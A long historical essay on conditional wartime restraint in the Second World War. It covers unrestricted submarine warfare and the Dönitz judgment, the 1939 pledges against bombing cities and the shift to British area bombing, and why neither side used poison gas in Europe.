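In September 1939 probably neither Germany nor Britain wanted unrestricted submarine warfare. Hitler wanted to keep the war small, and Britain depended on its merchant shipping and had little use for submarine attacks on trade. The British kept to the rule for some time after the Germans had largely dropped it. On 12 December 1939, eight weeks after Dönitz's order, the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* at 2,000 yards. *Salmon* surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, but a German aircraft chased the submarine off. *Salmon*'s captain reported that he had no special instructions about the *Bremen* and thought himself bound by international law. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, according to Legro, so he could lawfully have torpedoed it. Britain also lost little by restraint, because its surface fleet had already driven much of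 Germany's trade from the sea. Britain did not begin unrestricted attacks until the spring of 1940.

By the middle of October, the German navy wanted the change, and by January so did Hitler, at least in the areas he had approved. Germany might have kept the rule for a few months if Britain had left its merchant ships unarmed and told them to stop when challenged, because the navy's legal case rested on the British measures and Hitler still had reasons to hold back. But the German draft on armed ships suggests that the navy was looking for exceptions from the first day, and German submarine doctrine was built around attacks on trade. The British precautions seem to have brought forward the attacks on British ships and given Germany a better justification for them. In that sense they were closer to being self-fulfilling than anything Germany did in January 1917, though they don't explain the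 attacks on neutrals.

### The American order of December 1941

The United States ordered its own unrestricted campaign about four and a half hours after the first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor. Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy, sent the order at 17:52 Washington time on 7 December 1941: "Execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare." Holwitt (2013), in *Interwar U.S. Submarine Development, Strategy, and Doctrine*, traces the order back through more than a year of planning, which suggests it was not simply retaliation.

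Until then the navy had trained its submarines to scout for the battle fleet and attack warships. It had long planned to blockade Japan in a war, using surface ships that would follow the prize rules. Its 1939 submarine doctrine allowed attacks on convoys and on positively identified armed merchant ships, and mentioned unrestricted attacks on trade only as "a last resort". Some captains believed other navies could hunt them as pirates if they broke the treaty.

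In November 1940 Stark proposed that, in a war with both Germany and Japan, the United States should defeat Germany first and meanwhile wear Japan down by blockade. His surface fleet was too weak to control the western Pacific, so the blockade would depend on submarines, which could hardly survive there if they had to surface and search ships. The war plan that followed in December provided for "strategical areas" closed to merchant ships. Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the fleet in the Far East, noticed the passage in January 1941. He wrote to Stark that raids on Japanese shipping could achieve a great deal if his submarines were free to wage "unrestricted" war, but that he would keep to the existing rules unless ordered otherwise. Stark replied that the problem was unlikely to arise, because the Japanese navy would probably operate or control all the shipping within Hart's reach.

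The Naval War College then recommended war zones open to unrestricted attack. The General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the navy, rejected the idea in 1941, but Stark kept the College's paper. Wisecup (2010), in a review of Holwitt's *Execute Against Japan*, notes that Stark did not ask the State Department for approval because he knew it would refuse, and that no document shows civilian leaders taking part in the decision. By the autumn, Stark and his chief planner intended to set up the zones "immediately upon the outbreak of war". In late November, Stark told Hart he would be authorized to wage unrestricted warfare if war came.

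Japan broke the rule first. Within minutes of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Japanese forces sank an unarmed American merchant ship, the *Cynthia Olson*. Holwitt thinks this would have given the United States ample ground for a reprisal, but that officials in Washington probably did not know about it when they ordered attacks on Japanese shipping. They had already planned those attacks whatever Japan did. He concludes that the decision was not made "on a whim or in reprisal", so it is poor evidence that one side's breach leads to the other's. But he thinks Germany's example helped make the decision seem permissible. If he is right, Germany's breach in the Atlantic weakened the protection of Japanese ships in the Pacific, although Japan had no part in that breach.

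The United States gained a great deal by breaking the rule. Japan started the war with about 6.3 million tons of merchant shipping, and American submarines sank almost 4.8 million tons. By early 1945 hardly any oil from Southeast Asia was reaching Japan. Holwitt believes that the United States would have adopted unrestricted warfare sooner or later, since it could not have defeated Japan without cutting off its supplies.

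The navy did not replace the 1930 rule with a new limit. It reissued its legal instructions in 1944 with the rule still in them, more than two years after ordering its submarines to ignore it. Slade Cutter, a submarine captain sickened by sinking fishing boats, asked his admiral what to do about them, and the admiral told him to let his conscience be his guide. Another captain, Dudley Morton, fired on men in the water and in lifeboats after sinking a transport in January 1943. He thought they were Japanese troops who would fight if they got ashore, but many were Indian prisoners of war from the British army. Holwitt traces the shooting to the navy's failure to set limits on unrestricted warfare.

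### The judgment on Dönitz

At Nuremberg, Kranzbühler sent written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet. According to Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz*, Kranzbühler wanted to prove that the American navy had interpreted the London rules as the German navy did, and that German conduct was therefore legal. He was not trying to show that the Americans were equally guilty. Nimitz answered that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

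The tribunal accepted part of the German case. Britain had armed its merchant ships and drawn them into its naval intelligence network, so the tribunal declined to find Dönitz guilty for his attacks on armed British merchant ships. But it held that sinking neutral ships without warning in the German zones violated the Protocol. It reasoned that governments knew about such zones from the First World War when they wrote the rule, and had made no exception for them (PHDN text).

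The Nuremberg tribunal ruled that Dönitz's orders not to rescue survivors also violated the 1936 rules. His lawyers argued that a submarine's own safety came first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The tribunal accepted that this might be true, but held that under the rules a commander who could not rescue a merchant ship's crew had to let the ship pass. It found insufficient proof that Dönitz had ordered survivors killed, but said his orders were ambiguous and deserved "the strongest censure".

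The tribunal found these breaches but did not base Dönitz's sentence on them. It cited in particular Nimitz's answers about the American submarine campaign and a British order, announced on 8 May 1940, to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Neither justified the German breaches as reprisals, because the British order came months after the German orders on neutral shipping and the American campaign was against Japan. The tribunal apparently thought it unfair to punish one man for something the victors had also done, whoever had started it. It sentenced Dönitz to ten years on other counts.

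The judgment left the rule valid but hard to enforce, because no state that had waged unrestricted submarine warfare could easily prosecute another for it. Nimitz said that the United States would probably wage it again in a future war. The Protocol remains in force, and in 1994 a group of lawyers and naval experts restated it in the San Remo Manual, an unofficial code for war at sea. The manual allows attacks without warning on enemy merchant ships that sail in convoy or carry guns able to damage a warship, so it permits some of what Germany ordered in the autumn of 1939. Neutral ships have more protection, because an attacker must first confirm that they are actively helping the enemy's war effort. German submarines in the zones of January 1940 had orders not to make that check.

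## Pledges not to bomb cities, 1939–1942

The 1936 Protocol set out fairly exactly what a submarine captain had to do before sinking a merchant ship. Bomber crews had no such treaty, and in September 1939 governments tried to fill the gap by exchanging telegrams. On 1 September, a few hours after Germany invaded Poland, President Franklin D. Roosevelt asked every government that might join the fighting to promise publicly not to bomb civilians or "unfortified cities" (Roosevelt, 1939, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*). He wanted them to rule this out in all circumstances, but in the same sentence he made the promise conditional "upon the understanding" that all their opponents would keep strictly to the same rules.

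### The replies

Britain accepted the same day. The British Embassy in Washington (1939) replied that the government would confine bombing to "strictly military objectives", and repeated Roosevelt's condition almost word for word. France stated its condition more bluntly. Its reply, forwarded by the American ambassador in Paris (Bullitt, 1939), said that France had already ordered its forces not to bomb civilians, but that it went "without saying" that it could take any action it considered appropriate if its adversary did not observe the same limits. On 3 September, the British Government (1939) sent Washington a joint declaration with France that contained a similar reservation and covered submarines and poison gas as well as bombing.

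Hitler's reply also made restraint depend on the enemy, though its wording seemed to go further than the others. Halifax read it to the House of Lords along with the German answer on gas. According to Hansard, Hitler wrote that sparing non-military targets "under all circumstances" was already his own view, and that he endorsed Roosevelt's request "unconditionally". Two sentences later he wrote that his orders to the air force would stand only if the opposing air forces kept to the same rule, which he called a "self-evident prerequisite". These statements do not strictly conflict, because the request he endorsed was for governments to make a declaration. He had told the Reichstag that day that an enemy who took his orders as a licence to fight by other methods would get an answer to "deprive him of hearing and sight", as The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939) reported.

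Poland was already under attack, and its government answered that because of Polish civilian losses, it doubted that Germany would comply, according to Papers Past's *Britain, France Will Fight “Civilised” War*.

### Did the promise cover Poland?

German aircraft bombed Warsaw six times on 1 September, a minister told the Commons later in the war (Hansard (1943)). If Halifax was right that Hitler's promise had no geographical limit, Germany broke it on the day he made it. In mid-September Hitler's headquarters announced in a broadcast that German forces would bomb open towns in Poland. British ministers had no contact with Berlin by then, but they told Parliament that they did not doubt the broadcast was authentic because so many reliable sources had corroborated it (Hansard (1939)).

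The American ambassador to Poland, Biddle, had fled south-east with the Polish government. In a telegram relayed through Bucharest, *The Minister in Rumania (Gunther) to the Secretary of State* (Biddle, 1939), he described low-flying aircraft that dropped incendiaries on the centre of Krzemieniec and machine-gunned its open market. He found it hard to explain much of the bombing except as a deliberate attempt to terrorise civilians. On 18 September Roosevelt (1939), in *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*, told the Polish president that he was deeply shocked, and asked the belligerents to renew their orders against bombing civilians. The same day, Germany sent a further declaration through the Swedish minister, welcoming Roosevelt's original appeal.

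The heaviest raids on Warsaw came on 25 September, shortly before the city surrendered. Polish troops were defending it by then, so Germany could argue that it was no longer "unfortified". Estimates of the death toll vary widely, partly because German artillery was also shelling the city.

The terms of their replies now allowed Britain and France to abandon their pledges, but they did not. According to the British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), Britain held back for expediency at least as much as for morality. Some highly placed officers thought the bombing of Poland had freed Britain from its promise, but the Luftwaffe, the German air force, was much stronger than Bomber Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that would have to attack Germany. Britain wanted time to train crews and build aircraft, and to keep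 the good opinion of neutral countries.

British commanders had received orders stricter than the public promise. Although Britain had publicly reserved the right to respond as it saw fit, its instructions to them were not to be relaxed, pending further orders, "even in retaliation" for indiscriminate bombing by the enemy. The British Government communicated these instructions to Washington on 12 September, and Lord Lothian (1939), the British ambassador, asked the Americans to treat them as highly confidential. He gave no reason, but one may have been that Germany would have had less to fear from the public reservation if it had known about the private order.

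### What counted as a military objective

None of the public replies defined a military objective, but the confidential British instructions defined it very narrowly. Commanders could attack warships, barracks, airfields, troop transports, stores or fuel belonging to the armed forces, and railways and roads in military use. They could not attack factories or bulk fuel stocks outside military sites. The government noted that these restrictions were stricter than a reasonable reading of international law required, and that they described a policy that might be expedient at the start of the war.

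Because the list was secret, Germany could not have known when Britain departed from it. The list was also not settled within the British government. On 7 September 1939 the Air Ministry's director of plans, Air Commodore John Slessor, wrote that indiscriminate attack on civilians would never be British policy, but he thought power stations and oil plants in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, would be legitimate targets. A year later Air Marshal Sir Charles Portal, then head of Bomber Command, suggested that the whole town of Essen could "for practical purposes" count as a military objective. Both men could have sincerely said that they accepted the promise to Roosevelt.

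### Bombing in the dark

Even an agreed list of targets would have been of little use, because British crews could seldom find them at night. In each of two daylight actions over the North Sea, on 14 and 18 December 1939, German defences destroyed half of the attacking bombers. Bomber Command then switched to flying at night, when fighters could seldom find its aircraft.

For a long time nobody in Britain knew how bad the results were. In August 1941 D. M. Butt, of the War Cabinet secretariat, examined more than six hundred photographs that night bombers had taken in June and July. He counted how many of the aircraft recorded as having attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

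| Conditions | Share within five miles of the target |
|---|---|
| All recorded attacks | one in three |
| French ports | two in three |
| The Ruhr | one in ten |
| Full moon | two in five |
| No moon | one in fifteen |

If Butt had counted every aircraft sent out, including those that never claimed to have attacked, each share would have been about a third lower. An aircraft within five miles of its target could be anywhere in an area of about seventy-five square miles. Officers at Bomber Command objected that the weather had been poor and that the sample covered only a tenth of the sorties. Portal, by then head of the RAF, thought the figures might be very inaccurate but accepted that navigation was perhaps the RAF's greatest operational problem.

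The 1939 instructions had already described it as clearly illegal to bomb a populated area in the hope of hitting a legitimate target that was known to be there but could not be precisely located. By Butt's figures, most night attacks on the Ruhr fit that description, whatever the crews intended. People on the ground could judge the attacks only by where the bombs fell, so a government could believe it was keeping its promise while its enemy, just as sincerely, counted violations every night.

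### The winter of 1939–1940

In the west, the restraint nonetheless lasted eight months. The French were especially anxious to preserve it. General Maurice Gamelin, the French supreme commander, thought that the less bombing there was, the better his chances of victory in the spring of 1940. In April he told the commander of British air forces in France that he opposed attacks on German industry because Germany would retaliate far more destructively. The British officer replied that he was living in a "fools' paradise" if he thought the Germans would spare industry any longer than suited them. Fear of reprisal was holding France back, which is how a conditional pledge is meant to work, but France would have had the same fear without any pledge.

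The two sides also exchanged small raids once without escalating. On the night of 16 March, German aircraft bombed the area around Scapa Flow, the British naval base in Orkney. Three nights later, Britain sent fifty bombers against a seaplane base on the island of Sylt, chosen because it was far from any inhabited area. Forty-one crews claimed to have hit the base, but photographs showed no apparent damage. Neither government treated the raids as the end of the understanding.

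However, both sides were also planning for less restrained bombing. On 9 October 1939 Hitler told the heads of his armed forces that bases in the Low Countries would help them to attack Britain from the air, and that "ruthless employment" of the Luftwaffe against the British will to resist would follow "at the given moment". That month the British Chiefs of Staff proposed a daylight attack on the Ruhr if German operations against France or Britain looked likely to be decisive. Because they expected heavy civilian casualties, including women and children, the attack would need to be justified by an earlier German act of a similar kind, such as unrestricted bombing of France or Britain, or numerous civilian deaths in an invasion of Belgium. Slessor complained that the Cabinet had "weakened" by adding this condition, because waiting for such an act might mean missing the best moment to attack.

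That paper is unusually direct evidence of how a government can use a reciprocity clause. Britain would want to bomb the Ruhr if it faced losing a land battle, which had nothing to do with the promise to Roosevelt, and it needed a German attack on civilians only as an excuse. But the clause was also a real restraint, or Slessor would not have minded it. By February 1940 Bomber Command thought it might lose half the attacking force under the daylight plan, and the air staff now preferred to attack oil plants, mostly by night.

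### Freiburg

Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940. That afternoon bombs fell on the German city of Freiburg and killed 57 people, 22 of them children. In its official report, Germany blamed enemy aircraft, called the raid a violation of international law and threatened retaliation.

German aircraft bombed Freiburg by mistake on 10 May 1940, according to Hoch (1956), *Der Luftangriff auf Freiburg am 10. Mai 1940*, which reconstructed the raid from dozens of witnesses and a few surviving documents. The government of Baden had announced in 1947 that Hitler ordered the raid, and in 1954 the state of Baden-Württemberg asked the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich to find out who was responsible. Hoch found that three Heinkel 111 bombers had taken off from Landsberg, in Bavaria, to attack an airfield near Dijon, and lost the rest of their squadron in cloud over the Black Forest.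 Their leader, a young lieutenant on his first combat mission of the campaign, saw a large town with an airfield through a gap in the cloud and mistook it for his target in France. Of the 69 bombs counted in Freiburg, 25 had failed to explode, probably because the crews had not switched on the device that charged the fuses.

The German armed forces could have established all this within a week. Observers on a hill outside the city had recognised the Heinkels and their markings and reported them by telephone. An unexploded bomb carried serial numbers from German factories. Its whistle was attached with both rivets and screws, a makeshift repair used at only three airfields, and of those only Landsberg had sent out bombers that afternoon. An officer ordered the observers to keep the finding secret. Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, was furious when he first heard of the raid and ordered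 an inquiry, but by the evening, when the radio blamed the enemy, he was delighted.

The raid produced a false report of a breach, which only the supposed victim could investigate. The report may even have deceived Hitler. His adjutant recalled that Göring told him the bombers' nationality was unexplained and that nothing pointed to German ones. Yet the false report does not seem to have caused anything. Germany had launched its offensive that morning, before the bombs fell, and Hoch's institute concluded that, once the facts were known, Freiburg had no bearing on how unrestricted air war began. The incident does show that a government may have little wish to learn the truth about a useful accusation, since the telephone log would have given the Germans a reason to keep the bargain that same day if they had wanted one.

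### Rotterdam and the decision of 15 May

On 14 May, German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam while Dutch and German officers were negotiating the city's surrender. The bombing killed between 800 and 900 people. Reports in Allied countries put the death toll in the tens of thousands.

The next day the War Cabinet allowed Bomber Command to attack east of the Rhine, and that night 99 bombers set out for oil and railway targets in the Ruhr. Britain would probably have sent them within days even if Germany had not bombed Rotterdam. On 23 April the British and French governments had agreed to bomb railway yards and oil plants in the Ruhr if Germany invaded the Low Countries, and Germany had since done so and had also broken through the French line at Sedan. Webster and Frankland thought the bombing of Rotterdam made it obvious that "the gloves were off", and it may well have ended the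 hesitation of ministers who had been debating such attacks since the invasion.

The British considered the attacks of 15 May consistent with their promise to Roosevelt because the crews had specific industrial targets. On 4 June the air staff warned Portal that night bombing must not "degenerate into mere indiscriminate action". It also told him that crews who could not find their main targets should attack anything they could identify, including whatever was lit up.

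Portal soon saw a reason to prefer targets in towns. In July the air staff sent him a list of German aircraft factories and depots. He objected that most of them were in thinly inhabited country, where the very high percentage of bombs that inevitably missed would "hit nothing else of importance". His argument was about efficiency, and acting on it did not require breaking a promise. The 1939 instructions had treated damage around a target as a reason not to attack, but Portal now counted it as a benefit.

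### London and Berlin

In a directive of 1 August 1940, Hitler formally reserved to himself any decision to launch "terror attacks" on British cities as reprisals. On the night of 24 August, German bombs fell on central London for the first time. The usual explanation is that crews looking for other targets had lost their way. Other German aircraft attacked Birmingham, Bristol, Liverpool and South Wales that night.

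British bombers attacked Berlin on the following night, 25 August, and returned several times over the next ten days. Winston Churchill, now prime minister, suggested that Bomber Command spread its bombs as widely as possible over German cities. The air staff disagreed. On 5 September their deputy head, Sir Richard Peirse, told Churchill that British bombing worked because it was planned and relentless, whereas German night bombing was sporadic and mainly harassing. Peirse was badly wrong about how accurate British bombing was, but he was still arguing for attacks on particular targets.

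Hitler answered the Berlin raids in a speech on 4 September 1940. He said he had let British night attacks go unanswered for three months, hoping they would stop, and promised to wipe out British cities if Britain increased its attacks on German ones. Three days later the Luftwaffe made its first major raid on London. The bombing of British cities that followed, the Blitz, had killed more than 40,000 civilians by May 1941.

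On 11 September Portal proposed a new conditional threat. Britain would warn twenty German towns by radio, then answer each indiscriminate German attack on a British town by sending about 150 bombers to attack one of the twenty indiscriminately. The public warning and the one-for-one limit would have met some of the lawyers' requirements for a reprisal. The air staff did not adopt the plan. It is doubtful that it would have stopped the Blitz, because the threat would have had to make Germany abandon a campaign to which it was already committed.

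### Did one stray raid start it all?

Many accounts say that lost German crews hit London by accident, Churchill bombed Berlin in reply, and an enraged Hitler then began bombing London. Some add that this saved Britain by drawing the Luftwaffe away from the airfields of Fighter Command, which defended the country.

The political scientist George Quester developed the idea more carefully in *Deterrence before Hiroshima* (1966). He treated the sparing of cities as a tacit bargain that each government kept because it feared retaliation. On Quester's account, Hitler still had reasons to keep the bargain in the summer of 1940, but Churchill had a reason to end it, since German raids on London would relieve the pressure on British airfields. Hitler's August directive fits this reading because in it he treated attacks on cities as a separate step that needed his decision.

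Historians who have studied German planning, including Richard Overy, tend to give the Berlin raids a smaller part in the decision to bomb London. They point out that a heavy attack on London was part of Germany's preparations to invade, and a way to force the remaining British fighters into battle. Eleven months earlier, Hitler had already written of striking at the British will to resist. On this view, the Berlin raids gave him a public justification for the attack and perhaps settled its date.

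The second account seems closer to the truth. The chain depends on the German accident coming first, but by 24 August British bombers had been attacking targets in German towns for more than three months, and the Luftwaffe was already bombing several British cities at night. The official history also doesn't support the idea that Britain plotted to get London bombed. It says Churchill wanted the Germans to "get as good as they were giving". The accident probably led Britain to choose Berlin as a target on 25 August, and may therefore have brought forward the attack on London by days or weeks. But there is little reason to think Germany would otherwise have spared London while trying to force Britain out of the war.

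Still, Hitler's speech mattered. He presented the German attack as a response to British conduct, and British ministers presented theirs as a response to his. Each side could do this without lying about the bombs that had fallen on it, because neither air force could bomb accurately and there was no agreement on which targets were allowed.

### From targets to towns

Portal became head of the RAF in October 1940, and his views on towns soon became policy. A draft directive of 25 October proposed attacking twenty or thirty German towns, chosen for their size and the importance of the "military objectives" they contained, but somebody crossed out the word "military". Under the final version, issued five days later, Bomber Command was to begin a raid by starting fires and then bomb the fires so that the fire services could not control them. This method became known as area bombing. Oil plants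 remained the first choice on nights when crews could see them.

Retaliation was part of the reason for the change. Webster and Frankland describe a "positive eagerness" in the War Cabinet to hit back, and note that civilians, not the air force, took the initiative. But they also thought that the facts of night bombing alone made the change inevitable. If Germany had never bombed London, British crews still could not have found an oil plant in the dark, and Britain would still have had no other means of attacking Germany directly. It would have had to choose between bombing towns and hardly bombing at all. The RAF's long-standing faith in the bomber, which Legro would call its military culture, made the second choice very unlikely.

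Butt's report of August 1941 removed the remaining case for precise night attacks. By September the air staff had drawn up a plan to destroy 43 German towns with a combined population of about fifteen million. They based their estimates on data from the Blitz. German bombers had dropped about a ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants of Coventry in November 1940, and the staff estimated that the raid had cut the city's activity by 63 per cent and that recovery had taken 35 days. They reckoned that six such raids in succession would put a town beyond hope of recovery. The plan required 4,000 bombers, but Bomber Command had about 500 available each day. Portal told Churchill that a force of 4,000 could break Germany in six months. Churchill replied that it was "very disputable" whether bombing could decide the war, and that the British people had been "stimulated and strengthened" by the attacks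 on them.

On 14 February 1942 the air staff made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the main target of the bombing offensive. To prevent any misunderstanding, Portal wrote the next day that the aiming points were to be "the built-up areas, not, for instance, the dockyards or aircraft factories", even where the directive mentioned such places. The target list included Lübeck, a relatively unimportant port that was especially likely to burn, and Bomber Command attacked it on the night of 28 March.

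## Poison gas in Europe: a pledge that held, 1939–1945

By the spring of 1942 Britain and Germany had dropped nearly every limit on bombing each other's towns, but neither had used gas on the other. Both had stocks of it and aircraft that could deliver it. In September 1939 they had exchanged promises about gas and about bombing, on much the same condition. They kept the promises about gas until Germany surrendered.

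### The ban of 1899 and how it failed

An earlier ban had lasted less than a year of war. The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, signed at The Hague in 1899, committed governments to abstain from "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion" of asphyxiating or harmful gases. Britain joined in August 1907 (Foreign Office, 1907). The Declaration applied only in wars among its parties and lapsed if an outside state joined the war, but its narrow wording made it even easier to avoid. According to Schmidt's *Preparing for Poison Warfare* (2017), the ban did not cover irritants, gas released by any means other than a projectile, or shells that scattered shrapnel as well as gas.

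These gaps are one reason for the long dispute over who started gas warfare. Jones writes in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* that Germany, France and Britain had all researched chemical weapons before the war. French troops took tear-gas grenades to the front in 1914, and that October German guns fired shells containing an irritant. On 17 April 1915 a German communiqué accused the British of using asphyxiating gas near Ypres, in Belgium. German troops had already dug in gas cylinders for their own attack, so the accusation looks like a pretext.

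On 22 April 1915, German troops released about 150 tonnes of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French trenches. The gas opened a four-mile gap in the Allied line, which Germany lacked the reserves to exploit. A Cologne newspaper argued that letting smoke drift towards the enemy was lawful and "an extraordinarily mild method of war". Herbert Asquith, the British prime minister, told the king on 26 April that because the gas came from cylinders, Germany had perhaps not broken the literal terms of the ban.

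This made no difference to what Britain did. The British commander in France had asked for gas within a day of the attack. Lord Kitchener, the war minister, replied that he must consult the government before Britain fell "to the level of the degraded Germans", but he soon told a scientific adviser to do everything possible to let Britain retaliate. At the end of September British troops released gas from cylinders at Loos, but the cloud changed direction and gassed hundreds of their own men. They also used a new mortar to fire gas bombs, and Schmidt considers Britain the first country to have broken the letter of the Declaration. By the end of the war about a quarter of the artillery shells fired by both sides contained chemicals, according to von Hippel (2022).

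### The Geneva Protocol and its reservations

The *Geneva Protocol* (1925) closed the gaps in the 1899 Hague declaration by banning the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", however an army delivered them. It did not ban making or storing them.

Several governments added conditions when they joined the Geneva Protocol (The Trench, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2026). Britain attached two in April 1930 (Hansard, 1955). It was bound only towards states that had also joined, and it would "cease to be bound by the Protocol towards any Power at enmity" with the king if that power's forces, or those of its allies, did not respect the ban. The Soviet Union made both reservations too, according to a country list printed with the *Geneva Protocol* (1925). NTI, an American organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, describes the result as a no-first-use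 agreement.

The words about allies made the British clause very broad. Japan, which had not joined the Protocol, used gas in China and became Germany's ally in 1940. Read literally, the clause could have released Britain from its promise to Germany because of Japan's conduct. When Churchill restated British policy in 1942, he still promised that Britain would not use gas unless Germany used it first.

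Germany had ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1929 without a reservation, so the "full liberty of action" it claimed in September 1939 gave it roughly the same freedom to retaliate that Britain already had under its reservation. The United States had signed the Protocol, but the Senate had never approved it, so American restraint depended on what the president chose to say.

### The warnings of 1942 and 1943

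In September 1939 Halifax could give only his own interpretation of whether the German promise covered every front. Churchill answered that question for one ally in a broadcast on 10 May 1942, after Stalin warned him that Germany was preparing to use gas in the east. He said Britain would treat the "unprovoked use" of gas against the Soviet Union exactly as if Germany had used it on Britain, but only "if we are satisfied" that Hitler was responsible. Britain would still decide for itself whether this condition had been met, but the threshold was higher than in the German note.

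The surviving texts differ on what Churchill threatened to hit. Von Hippel cites a version published in 1942 that threatens gas warfare "against military objectives in Germany". Moon's *Pressing at the Limits*, citing American staff papers and Churchill's memoirs, gives the wording as "upon the towns and cities of Germany". Bomber Command was already aiming at built-up areas, so Germans would probably not have noticed the difference.

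Soon after Pearl Harbor, American officials disagreed about whether to make any pledge, according to American Heritage's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985). Secretary of State Cordell Hull wanted the United States to announce that it would observe the ban. Secretary of War Henry Stimson thought that an announcement would look weak and that only fear of retaliation deterred anyone, so it was best to "keep our mouths tight shut". The United States stayed silent until June 1942, when President Roosevelt warned Japan over the use of gas in China (*Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas*, 1942).

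A year later, on 8 June 1943, Roosevelt made a full conditional pledge. The United States would "under no circumstances" use such weapons unless its enemies used them first, and it would treat a gas attack on any Allied country, anywhere in the world, as an attack on itself. Papers Past's *Poison Gas Warfare* reports that he promised the fullest possible retaliation against munitions centres, seaports and other military objectives throughout the attacking country. Unlike Germany in 1939, he limited his threat to retaliation in kind.

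Germany called both warnings a cover for Allied first use. In 1942 it described Churchill as "mad with desperation" and accused him of inventing a German plan to hide his own. In June 1943 Berlin radio said that the "Anglo-Saxons" were always "creating an alibi" for forbidden weapons, according to the Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943). But nothing suggests that either warning moved Germany closer to using gas.

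At first Roosevelt's threat was partly a bluff. Kleber and Birdsell (1966) conclude in the US Army's official history, *The Chemical Warfare Service*, that the swift retaliation he promised in 1942 would have been impossible at the time.

The pledges also did not protect the people whom Germany was killing with gas in its extermination camps. In September 1944 the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, a small group with little support among established Jewish organisations, asked the American military chiefs to threaten to retaliate with gas unless the killing stopped. The chiefs' advisers expected Germany to continue the killing despite the threat. The Allies would then have to start unrestricted gas warfare or back down. The chiefs answered only that, from a military point of view, the proposal was outside their responsibilities. Moon concludes that the pledges protected members of a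 military coalition, and the Jews of occupied Europe had no government in it.

### British plans for the invasion beaches, 1940

Britain came close to abandoning its pledge within a year of the war's start. On 15 June 1940, after the evacuation from Dunkirk, the head of the army, Sir John Dill, proposed that aircraft spray gas on German troops if they landed in Britain, even if Germany had not used gas first. The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay* quotes Dill's argument that men crowded on a beach would be "a splendid target", and that a country fighting for its existence should use whatever offered the best chance of success.

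Dill's colleagues objected strongly. The director of home defence wrote that Britain would lose "the incalculable moral advantage of keeping our pledges" in return for a minor surprise, and that German retaliation would be very serious on a crowded island. Major General Henderson, one of Dill's subordinates, wrote that some people would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won.

Churchill supported Dill. On 30 June he wrote that there was no need to wait for the Germans, who would "certainly adopt" gas if they thought it would benefit them. His reasoning resembles that of Schelling's householder, who shoots because he expects the burglar to shoot. But Churchill also thought the beaches were an excellent target, and he might have wanted to use gas there even if he had fully trusted the Germans not to use it.

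The Royal Air Force assembled twelve squadrons to use gas against a German landing. Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) quotes a minute of 28 September in which Churchill said of gas: "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply". That minute concerned attacks on German civilians, so it doesn't prove that he had changed his mind about using gas on the beaches. Britain's promise not to use gas first held in 1940 mainly because the Germans never landed. If they had, Britain might well have broken it.

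British intelligence had meanwhile given Britain a good reason to build up its gas stocks. In October, Cavendish-Bentinck, Stephens and colleagues (1940) judged that Germany might make gas the main surprise of an invasion if it doubted that Britain could retaliate at once.

### Germany's nerve agents

Germany had developed nerve agents far more poisonous than mustard gas. In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at I. G. Farben, was looking for insecticides when he made tabun, which kills when inhaled or absorbed through the skin. Two years later he made sarin, which was ten times as toxic. A factory began producing tabun in 1942. The Allies had no nerve agents, and learned what the German ones were only when they captured some munitions near the end of the war.

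In May 1943 Hitler met Albert Speer, his armaments minister, and Otto Ambros, the I. G. Farben chemist who had built the factory, to discuss using chemical weapons against Soviet forces. Ambros advised against it because the Allies could produce more gas. Hitler agreed about the older gases but said that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros persuaded him that the Allies also knew of tabun and could make more of it than Germany could.

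Ambros was wrong, and von Hippel suggests a reason. American scientific journals seemed to have stopped publishing on the subject, but the censors were actually holding back papers on DDT, an insecticide the Germans already knew about. Von Hippel takes the conversation with Hitler from the records of the post-war trials, in which Ambros was a defendant with good reason to present himself as a restraining influence. However, Kleber and Birdsell also found that the Germans apparently believed the Allies had discovered new gases, so the mistake was not Ambros's alone.

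Germany's false belief that the Allies also had nerve gas helped the pledge hold. If Hitler had been sure that only Germany had it, he would have seen much more to gain from striking first. He would still have faced Allied mustard gas and bombers, though, so the mistake probably added to other reasons for restraint.

### Normandy and Churchill's minute of July 1944

The Normandy landings gave Germany its best opportunity to use gas. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground troops, thought that a light sprinkling of a persistent gas on Omaha Beach would have been decisive. But by June 1944 the Allies controlled the air, and German leaders feared a decisive gas attack on their own country. Germany had no large stock of protective clothing, and its transport system was close to collapse.

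The Allies worried that they might accidentally provoke a German gas attack. White phosphorus was legal for making smoke and starting fires, but it also burns people. Shortly before the landings, the British chiefs warned that using it mainly against troops might violate the Protocol, and that Germany might respond with gas. General Dwight D. Eisenhower, the supreme commander, refused to give it up. The dispute reached Churchill only on 21 June, after the first assault was over, and he apparently did not pursue it.

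By then German V-1 flying bombs were hitting London. They killed 2,700 people and damaged more than 200,000 homes. In a minute of 6 July, Churchill asked his military advisers for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would help Britain. He said he would use it only if it were a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year, and he called it absurd to consider morality. He estimated that Britain could deliver twenty tons of gas for every one that Germany did, and imagined drenching the cities of the Ruhr so that most of their people would need constant medical attention. The V-1s carried explosives, not gas, so a British gas attack would have been first use. Churchill did not mention the Protocol or his promise of 1942 in the minute, which The Herald prints almost in full.

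Churchill was nevertheless sure that the Germans had refrained from using gas in Normandy only because, as he wrote, "they fear the retaliation". He did not expect the same fear to stop Britain from using gas.

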